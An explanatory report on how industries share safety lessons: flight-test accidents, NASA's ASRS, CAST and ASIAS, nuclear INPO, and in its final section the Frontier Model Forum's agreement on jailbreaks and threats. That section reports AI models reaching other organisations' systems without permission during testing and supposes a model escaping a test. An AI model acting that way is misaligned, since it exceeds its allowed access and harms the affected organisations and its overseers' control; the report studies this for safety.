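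Comparing the table with Huff's count doesn't establish whether accidents became more or less common, because it is unclear whether Huff counted only fatal ones. At least ten of Houle's 37 events from 1995 to 2002 were fatal, and they killed 33 people. Huff counted 15 accidents and 24 deaths over a period of similar length. If Huff included non-fatal accidents, the total more than halved, from 37 to 15. If not, fatal accidents rose by up to half. Deaths fell by about a quarter in either case.

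Statistics for aviation as a whole don't separate out professional flight testing either. A Boeing table reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation puts 123 of 2,030 airliner accidents in one category for maintenance tests, ferry flights, positioning, training and demonstrations. AVweb's *Experimental Fatal Accident Rate Held Steady In 2025* reports 42 fatal accidents in the FAA's experimental category in fiscal 2025, but 29 involved amateur-built aircraft. For another year, AVweb's *Experimental Aircraft Show Improved Safety Stats* reports 37, only one of which involved a research and development aircraft, the group closest to professional testing.

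Amateur-built aircraft have a known accident rate for first flights, because every new homebuilt makes one. Garr (2007), in *Reduction of Human Factors-Related Accidents During the Flight Test of Homebuilt Aircraft*, found that just over 1 per cent of homebuilts in 2002–2004 had an accident on their first flight, and 3.3 per cent had one within 40 flight hours. The magazine Kitplanes found 90 first-flight accidents among 11,700 new homebuilts over nine years, or about 0.77 per cent, and called this a minimum. These figures can't be applied to professional crews such as Boeing's or Gulfstream's. Calculating a rate for professionals would require a count of their first flights, programmes or test hours, as well as their accidents.

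Researchers have studied the causes of accidents more than their rates. In *Maintenance Check Flight Accidents*, Nagy started from a catalogue of airliner accidents on non-routine flights, compared cases from three generations of airliners, and traced the common patterns to the regulations behind them. NASA's *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* examined eight mishaps, from Apollo to commercial suborbital flight. Such studies can find weaknesses that several accidents share, but they can't show how often the same weaknesses were present in programmes that ended safely, or whether sharing lessons made any of them less common.

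### How many accidents would it take?

Even with a perfect count of accidents, a moderate improvement would take a very long time to detect. Suppose test crews fly the same amount in two periods, accidents occur independently, and sharing cuts them by 30 per cent. If we expect N accidents in the earlier period, we expect 0.7N in the later one, a gap of 0.3N.

Chance blurs that gap. The number of rare, independent events in a period typically varies by about the square root of its average, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(N + 0.7N), or √(1.7N). To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For a study to have an 80 per cent chance of passing that test, the expected gap must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, which makes 2.8 in all:

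0.3N = 2.8 × √(1.7N), so N = 2.8² × 1.7 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 148

The study would therefore need about 150 accidents in the earlier period and about 100 in the later one. Huff's 15 accidents in roughly eight years come to just under two a year, and at that rate each period would have to last 79 years.

| Real fall in accidents | Accidents needed in the earlier period | Length of each period at Huff's pace |
|---|---|---|
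| 30 per cent | 148 | 79 years |
| 50 per cent | 47 | 25 years |
| 70 per cent | 21 | 11 years |
| 80 per cent | 15 | 8 years |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest numbers, but the general result doesn't depend on the details. The committee's work since 1994 could have produced a statistically detectable drop in accidents only if it prevented about half of them or more and somebody had kept consistent records for a similar period beforehand. A lack of visible improvement would therefore be weak evidence against sharing.

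A visible improvement would also need an explanation, because much else has changed:

- Better simulation lets engineers find some dangerous behaviour before anyone flies.
- Telemetry lets engineers on the ground watch the measurements and stop a test.
- If manufacturers launch fewer new types, crews have fewer chances to crash.
- Some prototypes now fly without anyone aboard. When an electric prototype crashed in California in early 2022, nobody was hurt for that reason, as the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter pointed out.

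The largest fall in accidents probably came before the committee existed. According to Solski, in *Flight Test Safety*, testers of American fighters and bombers had about 25 accidents a year in the 1950s, when the philosophy was "fly, crash, fix, fly". Solski, an instructor at the National Test Pilot School, gives no source for the figure. He attributes the change to the rising cost of prototypes in the late 1950s and 1960s and to computer simulation, which let engineers study failures before an aircraft was built. If he is right, manufacturers had strong reasons to make testing safer decades before the committee was formed.

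### Do organisations learn from other people's failures?

Some industries have enough failures for researchers to measure whether organisations learn from them. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) used accidents and incidents at US airlines in the 1980s and 1990s to test whether the variety of causes behind an airline's past mishaps affected its later accident rate. Airlines with more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents, presumably because they couldn't blame the pilot each time and had to look further. The benefit was mainly confined to specialist airlines, while generalist airlines learned more from outside, including from other carriers' experience.

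Rocket launching is a closer match for flight testing, since in both a small number of organisations fly new and expensive machines. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined how organisations' past satellite launches affected their later ones. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the knowledge they gained from failures faded more slowly. However, rockets fail far more often than test aircraft crash, and an organisation that has just lost a rocket has a strong reason to find out why. The main result compares learning from failure with learning from success, so it doesn't show how much a company learns from listening to a competitor.

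The most relevant study for near misses is *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016). Using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007, they statistically compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

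That fits the G650 programme, which carried on after two unexpected rolls. It also suggests that a speaker who wants competitors to learn from a near miss should explain how close it came to killing someone. An audience that hears only about a technical curiosity may not change anything.

These studies support the idea that people can learn from others' failures, but none of them tests voluntary sharing. When an airliner crashes, official investigators publish the causes, and regulators may order every airline to make the same repair. An airline can therefore become safer after a competitor's crash even if no one there learned much from it. None of the committee's channels can be used to order repairs.

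*Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of the wider research, distinguishes the chance to learn from the motivation and ability to do so. A workshop mainly provides the chance. An engineer also needs the time and authority to change a test plan, and those depend on the employer.

### What the committee can point to

The Flight Test Safety Committee's supporters have testimony, such as the Australian test pilot's, and examples of changed practice. In the committee's April 2022 newsletter, Art Tomassetti, then its chairman, considered how he would justify the cost of a workshop to a boss. He wrote that he came back better at his job, but added, "No, I can't quantify it".

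Practices are easier to trace. After a Bell 525 helicopter crashed during a test in July 2016, the NTSB made a recommendation about recorders. The Flight Test Safety Committee responded with guidance on using cockpit voice recorders and flight data recorders in flight tests, which it announced in January 2019, two and a half years after the crash. The G650 guidance had taken more than twice as long. Recorders can help investigators explain the next accident, so this guidance could lead to more lessons as well as safer tests. There is no count of how many manufacturers adopted it.

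Colonel Douglas Wickert of the US Air Force spoke about risk at the test pilots' society's 2018 symposium. According to the same newsletter, David Kern, the flight safety officer at the FAA's Atlanta certification office, then made a video of the talk mandatory training for the office's test pilots and engineers, who may not have attended. Wickert had quoted Huff's count of accidents and deaths exactly, but he told the newsletter's editor that he had never heard of the Flight Test Safety Committee. After 24 years, the committee's information had reached a senior test officer without the committee's name, and presumably without its database or guidance.

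Another study suggests how shared lessons could help even when nobody can calculate the odds. *Uncovering the Test Pilots' Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that test crews used statistical tools alongside precautionary rules of thumb. Using both took more effort but dealt with the risks they had identified even when the statistics were unreliable. Other crews' experience is an obvious source of such rules. The study describes how testers work but doesn't compare the accident records of those who share lessons with the records of those who don't.

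### Known causes that came back

Houle's files contain many repeated accidents, even though the need to check that the controls move the right way is widely known. Crews took off with the gust locks engaged in the B-17 prototype in 1935 and in a DHC-4A transport in 1992, and both crashes killed people. Misrigged ailerons brought down an Avro Tudor in 1947, killing four people. In 2006 a Spectrum 33 business jet rolled and crashed on take-off in Utah, killing two, and investigators found that mechanics had reversed the linkages in its aileron controls.

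Accidents have recurred even more often in one kind of helicopter test. Crews cut the power and land, working gradually towards the limit, to find the heights and speeds from which a pilot can land safely after an engine failure. The Flight Test Safety Committee's index and Houle's table together list eight accidents in such tests between 1983 and 1997, involving helicopters from Robinson, Bell, Enstrom and McDonnell Douglas. Nobody died, but the landings wrecked or damaged the aircraft.

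During a test of a modified Bell helicopter at Leadville, Colorado, in September 1996, the tail boom hit the ground on two runs. The crew tried again, landed hard and lost the tail boom and both skids. Two months later McDonnell Douglas had the first of its three accidents with the MD600N at Flagstaff. When the third happened in January 1997, 58 days after the previous one, the company apparently hadn't finished studying how to prevent another. Later analysis indicated that a difference of about one second in the pilot's control movement was critical, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's copy of the table.

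These repeats are weaker evidence against sharing than they seem. A crew can't measure a limit without approaching it, so even a well-informed team will sometimes land hard. An accident list also omits every crew that heard the lesson and flew safely. Eight accidents in 14 years could mean that nobody was learning, or that hundreds of tests went well because people were. It is impossible to tell which without knowing how many tests were flown.

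Unplanned first flights are harder to excuse. In a high-speed taxi test, the pilot accelerates along the runway without intending to take off. The Flight Test Safety Committee newsletter of February 2019 describes how Tony LeVier took off unintentionally in a U-2 spy plane in 1955, and how the same thing happened with the YF-16 fighter in 1974. It happened twice more in December 2018. A flying car crashed near Detroit and injured its pilot, a co-founder of the company, who said he should never have taxied it without first correcting its centre of gravity. Seventeen days later, a restored XP-82 fighter took off during a taxi test.

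The committee already had a recommended practice on readiness for a first flight, apparently since 2012. Huff advised treating such taxi tests like first flights, with the aircraft, monitoring team, chase aircraft and emergency services all ready. However, a small flying-car company and a restoration project were not obvious audiences for this advice.

### From Embraer to Gulfstream

Embraer's 1999 wingtip strike with the ERJ-135 and the 2011 G650 crash are the best pair of events for examining whether one company's lesson was available to the next.

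Embraer's experience was not secret. US investigators had summarised the event, and the Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *2004 FTSW Program* (2004) lists a later safety workshop talk by Embraer on risk analysis for the same type of test, the Embraer 170's minimum unstick speed ("VMU") tests. The programme doesn't show whether the speaker mentioned the ERJ-135, but the speaker would have had good reason to, because Embraer had scraped a wingtip in such a test.

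So the lesson was available at least seven years before the G650 tests to anyone who read the investigators' summary, and probably to anyone at the workshop. We don't know whether it reached the G650 team. Even if someone from Gulfstream attended in 2004, that person may have left the company or moved to other work by 2011.

An engineer who knew the ERJ-135 lesson could have filled the gap in Gulfstream's hazard analyses by adding a low-altitude stall and an uncommanded roll as hazards. Reviewers might then have asked how the team knew its safety margin.

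It might still not have been enough. Gulfstream's engineers could reasonably have attributed the ERJ-135's trouble to its short fuselage, and a talk about another company's aircraft would not have corrected their own calculations.

A company that didn't act on warnings from its own aircraft might not have acted on warnings from a competitor either. The case is therefore stronger evidence that lessons are hard to use than that they are hard to obtain.

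Some lessons take a long time to reach a workshop. In October 1998 a Learjet 45 ran off the side of a runway in Virginia during its eleventh run of the day through a trough of water, hit a support vehicle, rolled over and burned. The three people aboard survived. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *2008 Flight Test Safety Workshop* (2008) lists a Bombardier talk on the lessons of that accident, nine and a half years after it happened. Bombardier may have shared them elsewhere sooner.

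### Test flights by people who aren't testers

Two recent crashes suggest that the channels may be least useful to the crews who most need them. In February 2024 a Hawker 900XP business jet crashed near Westwater, Utah, during stall tests after maintenance. According to AIN's *Business Aircraft Accident Reports* (2026), investigators cited icing and inadequate training. In October 2025 a closely related Hawker 800XP crashed near Bath, Michigan, killing all three aboard. It was on its first flight since arriving for maintenance in March, and a stall test was due.

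Staff at the Michigan maintenance company, Duncan Aviation, said they had given the captain a list of experienced test pilots for hire. The crew couldn't arrange for one and decided to do the test itself. So the basic lesson, that stall tests need a properly trained crew, was available to them in a practical form. It is less clear how much they could have learned from the Utah crash, since AIN covered the findings only after the second accident. The two crashes may also have had different immediate causes.

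These pilots had little reason to attend a flight test workshop, because flight testing wasn't their profession. The same was probably true of the people who took off by accident in December 2018. A few cases can't establish a pattern, and Gulfstream, a well-connected manufacturer with a full-time test department, doesn't fit this one. But if sharing mainly helps people who already take part in it, the committee could make its regular audience safer and still have little effect on the total number of test-flight accidents.

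### A question small enough to answer

Flight testers could measure whether shared material helps a team find hazards, which would not require waiting decades for enough accidents. The US Air Force has already compared two safety methods in a similar way, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee newsletter of February 2019. For a software update to the B-1B bomber, a test team analysed the hazards in the usual way and also with systems-theoretic process analysis, which models a system as a set of control and feedback loops. The new method took about 80 hours, compared with 8 to 16 for the old one, and produced similar results. This comparison was one of ten such studies across four test wings, and the Air Force later introduced the new method gradually where it seemed appropriate.

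The committee could do the same with SAFETY NET. It could give several teams the same test plan, let half of them search the old records after their own brainstorming, and have experienced reviewers count the serious hazards that each team missed. If the teams that searched the records missed no fewer, the committee would have good reason to doubt that the database helps. If they missed fewer, the committee would have better evidence within weeks than it has now, though it still wouldn't know how many accidents the records prevent.

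## What do the stronger sharing systems of airlines and nuclear power add?

The flight testers' committee runs on volunteers and cannot offer contributors legal protection. Airlines and nuclear power companies in the United States have stronger sharing systems with paid staff. Both industries operate often enough that the results can be counted, but it is still hard to tell how much of any improvement came from sharing.

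### Reports to a neutral host

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. As NASA (2026) recounts in a fiftieth-anniversary history, that airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

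The FAA wanted to collect such near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US private pilots' association, the agency recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the system. So the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, and NASA runs it. A report goes through four steps:

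1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident and sends the report to NASA.
2. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation reads it and removes whatever could identify the reporter.
3. If the report suggests a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible.
4. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

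Airlines add protected reporting, in which law or agreement limits how a safety report can be used against the people who made it. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, to punish anyone. The FAA also gives pilots an incentive to report, described in its Advisory Circular 00-46F. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

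The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also excludes violations that show a lack of qualification or competence. It binds only the FAA, so an employer or a court could still act on what it learned from other sources.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports. NASA says the system contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight. Railways, hospitals and cybersecurity specialists have copied the design, and some people propose doing the same for AI.

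Nobody has measured how many accidents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) prevents, and NASA calls the number unknowable. Reports are voluntary, so a sudden rise in reports of one problem may mean only that pilots have been talking about it. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency doesn't verify the reports.

Test pilots can use ASRS too, but it suits them less well than it suits airline crews. Removing names can hide which of thousands of Boeing 737 crews filed a report, but a report about a prototype still identifies its maker. The waiver also protects only individuals, and only from the regulator.

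### A team that can commit its members

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In response, a White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to achieve this cut. CAST's members include airlines, unions, the FAA, NASA, Boeing and Airbus.

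Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part, described the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007). Each organisation sends a senior official with the authority to commit it to specific actions. Members may speak in confidence, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission. Taking part is voluntary, but once the team agrees on a measure, it expects every member's support.

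CAST started with crashes in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as on TWA 514. A team took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries, wrote out the sequence of events in each and listed what went wrong. It proposed 106 possible remedies and scored each for its likely effect. Another team then asked whether the remedies were technically possible and affordable, how long they would take, and whether the public would accept them. These remedies and the best ideas from a study of landing accidents became 13 projects. By October 2007 CAST had 65 projects on all subjects and had completed 40 of them.

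The Flight Test Safety Committee has nothing like this second stage, and no company has promised to act on its guidance.

### The 83 per cent

CAST's best-known result is an 83 per cent fall in the risk of dying on a US airline flight, though sources describe the figure differently. A description of CAST published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, gives it as a fall in "fatality risk" from 1998 to 2008. ASIAS, the airlines' data-sharing programme, calls it a fall in the fatal accident rate and says CAST reported it in autumn 2007. But the AeroSafety World article from December 2007 put the fall at 73 per cent.

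Fatality risk differs from a fatal accident rate, which counts an accident with one death the same as one with no survivors. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of slides from the UN's civil aviation agency, explains that fatality risk is the sum of the shares of people aboard killed in each accident, divided by the number of flights. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that kills half counts as 0.5. From 1987 to 2000, 77 accidents added up to 43.9 in about 118 million flights, so a person boarding a randomly chosen flight had about one chance in 2.7 million of dying.

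The 73 per cent came from a model. CAST's analysts weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident. If they judged that a terrain warning system would have had a 60 per cent chance of preventing a crash that killed everyone, the system would remove 0.6 of an aircraft from the historical total. This is a reasonable way to choose between projects, but it measures how well experts expect their own projects to work. It isn't clear whether the 83 per cent came from a later run of the model or was an observed fall.

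The table compares ICAO's figures with later accident data from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) as a rough check. Both periods include 2000.

| | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal and hull-loss accidents | 77 | 65 |
| Accidents per year | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Full-aircraft equivalents | 43.9 | 13.9 |
| Full-aircraft equivalents per year | 3.1 | 0.6 |

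The risk per year fell by about 81 per cent, without adjusting for changes in the number of flights. That is roughly the claimed fall, and it lasted. The number of accidents only halved, but the average accident also became much less deadly.

Crediting the fall to CAST is harder. According to Duke's *Safer Skies* (2003), the original goal used the accident rates of 1994–96 as its baseline. Those years were unusually bad, so rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway. CAST's own data set goes back to 1987, which reduces this problem. It also includes the small commuter airliners that moved into the main airline category in 1997. That change makes before-and-after comparisons difficult in the official statistics, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

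Flying was becoming safer everywhere at the time. MIT News reports Arnold Barnett's finding that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in the next ten years, a 52 per cent fall in risk. The same trend in the United States would account for 52 of the 83 points, leaving 31 for everything particular to the country, including luck. The comparison is a little unfair to CAST, because other countries adopted some of its measures (China had committed itself to 27 by 2007). But the description NHTSA published also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities".

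Confidential sharing deserves even less credit for the decade's improvement. The first CAST teams worked mainly from official accident reports, and ASIAS, which pools the airlines' private data, only opened in October 2007. The 83 per cent improvement is therefore better evidence for the value of analysing published accidents together and committing companies to act on the results than for the value of confidential sharing.

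AeroSafety World reported that CAST expected its measures to cost $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. The savings estimate depends on the same model, but even if the model overstated the savings fivefold, the measures would have paid for themselves in about four years.

### Pooled flight data

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) was meant to find dangers before they caused crashes. Airlines contribute their employees' voluntary safety reports and the data their aircraft record on routine flights. Analysts combine these with air traffic controllers' reports, radar tracks and weather records. The FAA funds the programme, but MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. The government requested $15 million for the programme for 2014, according to The Washington Times (2013).

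Seven airlines joined in 2007. By September 2020 there were 41, and by the FAA's count they flew 99 per cent of airline operations, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021). More than 220 operators have now joined, including operators of private aircraft and helicopters.

This design avoids two problems that probably weakened the flight test database. Aircraft already record the data, so nobody has to fill in a form for each hazard. Airlines also get useful information in return. In *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013), Paul Morell, then head of safety at US Airways, said he could compare his airline with the pooled figures and see whether others had the same trouble at a particular airport.

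In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident to prompt them. At Denver, pilots approaching two parallel runways kept getting collision warnings. An ASIAS analysis led to a new approach path in 2022, angled three degrees away from the neighbouring one. The change ended what ASIAS describes as a decade-long effort.

Flight testers have much less data to pool than airlines do. Airlines fly similar aircraft into the same airports thousands of times a day, so an odd pattern stands out. A test programme may fly a manoeuvre only a few dozen times, in an aircraft unlike any other. The closest equivalent to the airlines' pooled data is the collection of results from decades of engine-cut tests held by the manufacturers' council.

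The airlines protect their data even from accident investigators. Under a November 2012 memorandum, the NTSB can ask for ASIAS information only after a US airline has an accident in the United States. It makes an informal enquiry, then a formal request, and a joint group examines the data at MITRE. The ASIAS executive board decides whether the NTSB may publish anything. If the board refuses, the investigators still know where to look, but they can't use the data in their report. In return, the NTSB gives ASIAS related flight recorder data from its archive.

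Nobody may use the data to judge an individual airline. For example, the NTSB could not compare a crew that was slow to deploy the spoilers on landing with the industry norm, but it could probably publish a comparison of how fuel systems ice up across several airlines. The rule keeps airlines contributing, but it also means investigators may learn something about the cause of an accident and be unable to tell the public.

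Secrecy also limits the regulator. DOT OIG found that the FAA didn't give its own inspectors ASIAS's national trend information, which could have improved their oversight of airlines. The FAA also had no robust process for deciding which requests to analyse first, and didn't expect full predictive capabilities until 2025. An independent committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called the collaboration between CAST and ASIAS "invaluable" for immediate safety, but thought the two might not be the best place to look for unknown hazards.

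### New protection, and a collision

In 2024 ASIAS became part of the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), a joint body of industry and government that assigns problems to CAST and similar teams. USAST was still meeting in July 2026, according to the helicopter trade association that hosted the meeting (VAI, 2026). The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would protect what companies submit to USAST and to its new register of safety issues.

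A federal statute lets the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted safety information, even from people who request it under freedom of information law, once it has issued an order explaining why. The proposed protection would last indefinitely, but it would exclude crimes, falsification, substance abuse, and reckless or intentional misconduct. It would also exclude reports that "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility", a broad phrase that could make a cautious lawyer hesitate to rely on the protection.

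The order would also protect information about whether a company had carried out a recommended measure, so the public might not learn who had ignored one. Aircraft manufacturers can contribute to the register. A flight test hazard that affected several of them might qualify, though the register is meant for problems across the national airspace. The protection would bind the FAA and other agencies that receive the information from it, but it would not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy.

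On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. ASIAS had begun studying the risk of mid-air collisions in 2008. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) listed a lack of "proactive data sharing and safety analysis" among the safety issues. According to FedScoop, the investigators concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had had "multiple opportunities" to identify the danger.

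On at least one of those opportunities, after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter near the airport, a working group clearly advised moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. As with the G650, people noticed the near miss, but those in charge did not change the plan.

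The Army's part of the system was also weak. The NTSB asked the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters and to find out what discouraged its pilots from filing safety reports. The NTSB also asked the FAA for a public database of close encounters between aircraft. Tracking data can reveal those encounters, so the database would not need confidential reports.

The collision also shows that a single accident can decide whether the industry meets its target. The follow-on goal was to halve airline deaths, from 8.9 per 100 million people aboard in fiscal 2007 to 4.4 in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Transportation (2023). US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so the 64 deaths on the airliner alone come to about 6.4 per 100 million, above the target.

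### Inspections by fellow nuclear operators

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 also repeated a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Their instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that this could happen again, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake.

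The presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. They were motivated mainly by the belief that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power throughout the country, which is why Joseph Rees's book on the institute is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Most also had regional monopolies, so they had less to lose than aircraft makers by helping one another.

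INPO collects reports of events from the plants, picks out the important ones and sends recommendations to all of them. It also inspects each plant about every two years. The inspectors, who include experienced staff from other companies, spend about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work. They check whether the plant has acted on earlier recommendations, which nobody does for the flight testers' guidance. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

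The inspection reports and ratings are confidential, but INPO shows the ratings to the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the others, who know that an accident there could ruin them too. The companies' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Legal protection came partly from the courts. In 1992 a federal appeals court, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold from the public reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

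INPO's peer pressure has sometimes needed the backing of the NRC, which can shut a plant. Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. While the closed plant was losing money every day, INPO's president sent the owner a damning letter, and the owner's top executives left.

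The average nuclear reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Each shutdown is a response to something going wrong, so the drop suggests that plants were running better, but it is weak evidence about the risk of rare, severe accidents. INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed more inspectors at the plants. Since every operator joined INPO, its effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members.

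### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole.

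INPO's inspectors had visited the plant regularly while the acid was damaging the lid, but they had not stopped the damage. The industry had known since the 1980s that leaking boric acid could corrode steel, and in 2001 inspectors had found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles at a plant in South Carolina. Davis-Besse's staff had seen acid deposits on the lid and repeatedly failed to clean them all off and look underneath.

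The regulator failed too. NRC staff wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 and had drafted an order, but they let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC about its inspections.

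Davis-Besse had plenty of shared lessons, inspections and outside pressure. This is one reactor out of about a hundred, so it doesn't prove that INPO's system is ineffective. But confidentiality made the failure harder for outsiders to notice, and they could not have read INPO's reports to find out why it hadn't caught the problem earlier.

| | Flight testers | ASRS | ASIAS and CAST | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
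| Host | Volunteer committee; closed council of manufacturers | NASA | MITRE holds the data; industry and government jointly run the teams | The industry's own institute, with paid staff |
| Legal protection | None of its own; only terms of attendance | FAA can't use reports to punish; waives some penalties | FAA can withhold voluntary submissions; agreements limit other uses | NRC can withhold what INPO gives it voluntarily |
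| Funding | Small workshop surplus and sponsors | FAA | FAA for ASIAS; members pay for their own safety measures | Member companies |
| Duty to take part | None | None | None, but members must support agreed measures | None in law; every operator belongs, under pressure from peers and the insurer |
| Independent investigation | NTSB, after accidents | None by NASA, which doesn't verify reports | NTSB, with case-by-case access to ASIAS | NRC, which has its own inspectors |
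| Measured effect | None | None; prevented accidents "unknowable" | Fatality risk fell by about four-fifths; the part due to sharing is unknown | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns; the part due to INPO is unknown |

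## What do AI developers tell one another about their failures now?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already have a closed safety group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to tell one another about dangers in their models. During 2026, models from four of the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reached other organisations' computer systems without permission while their developers were testing or training them. Each of those events could have been a warning to the other companies.

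### An agreement among six rivals

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what the members may share:

- flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards
- threats, meaning people who try to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

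The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and planning for incidents. Using a rival's admission in a sales pitch would break the agreement, much as it would break the terms of the flight testers' workshop.

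These categories fit attacks by outsiders better than a company's own mistakes. A new jailbreak clearly belongs in the first category. If a team mistakenly connects a test to the internet and a model gets out, the team could report the model's autonomy as a dangerous capability, but no category covers the mistake itself.

Outsiders know little about how the members use the agreement, whereas they can at least read the titles of the flight testers' talks. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. The Forum later said the exchange had led to "concrete safety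 and security improvements", but it gave no examples and no count of the reports.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies use the Forum to detect rivals who train cheaper models on their models' outputs, a practice called adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. This is the best-documented use of the Forum, and it protects the companies' income. It also protects the public, because a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a company that reports a copying attempt is reporting somebody else's misconduct, which is much easier than admitting its own error.

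Legal concerns appear to be an obstacle here as well. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked a congressional subcommittee for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could see information that companies had volunteered to the government. The Forum's members had spent a year working out the agreement's legal protections with their own lawyers before signing it, so probably only the authorities can settle the remaining doubts.

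### Looser exchanges

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results in August. Airbus and Boeing had similarly let each other's pilots fly the A380 and the 787. The 2025 exercise showed that rival AI developers could look for faults in each other's products and discuss them openly. But it covered how finished models behaved, not how safely the two companies ran their tests, and the 2026 events happened during testing and training.

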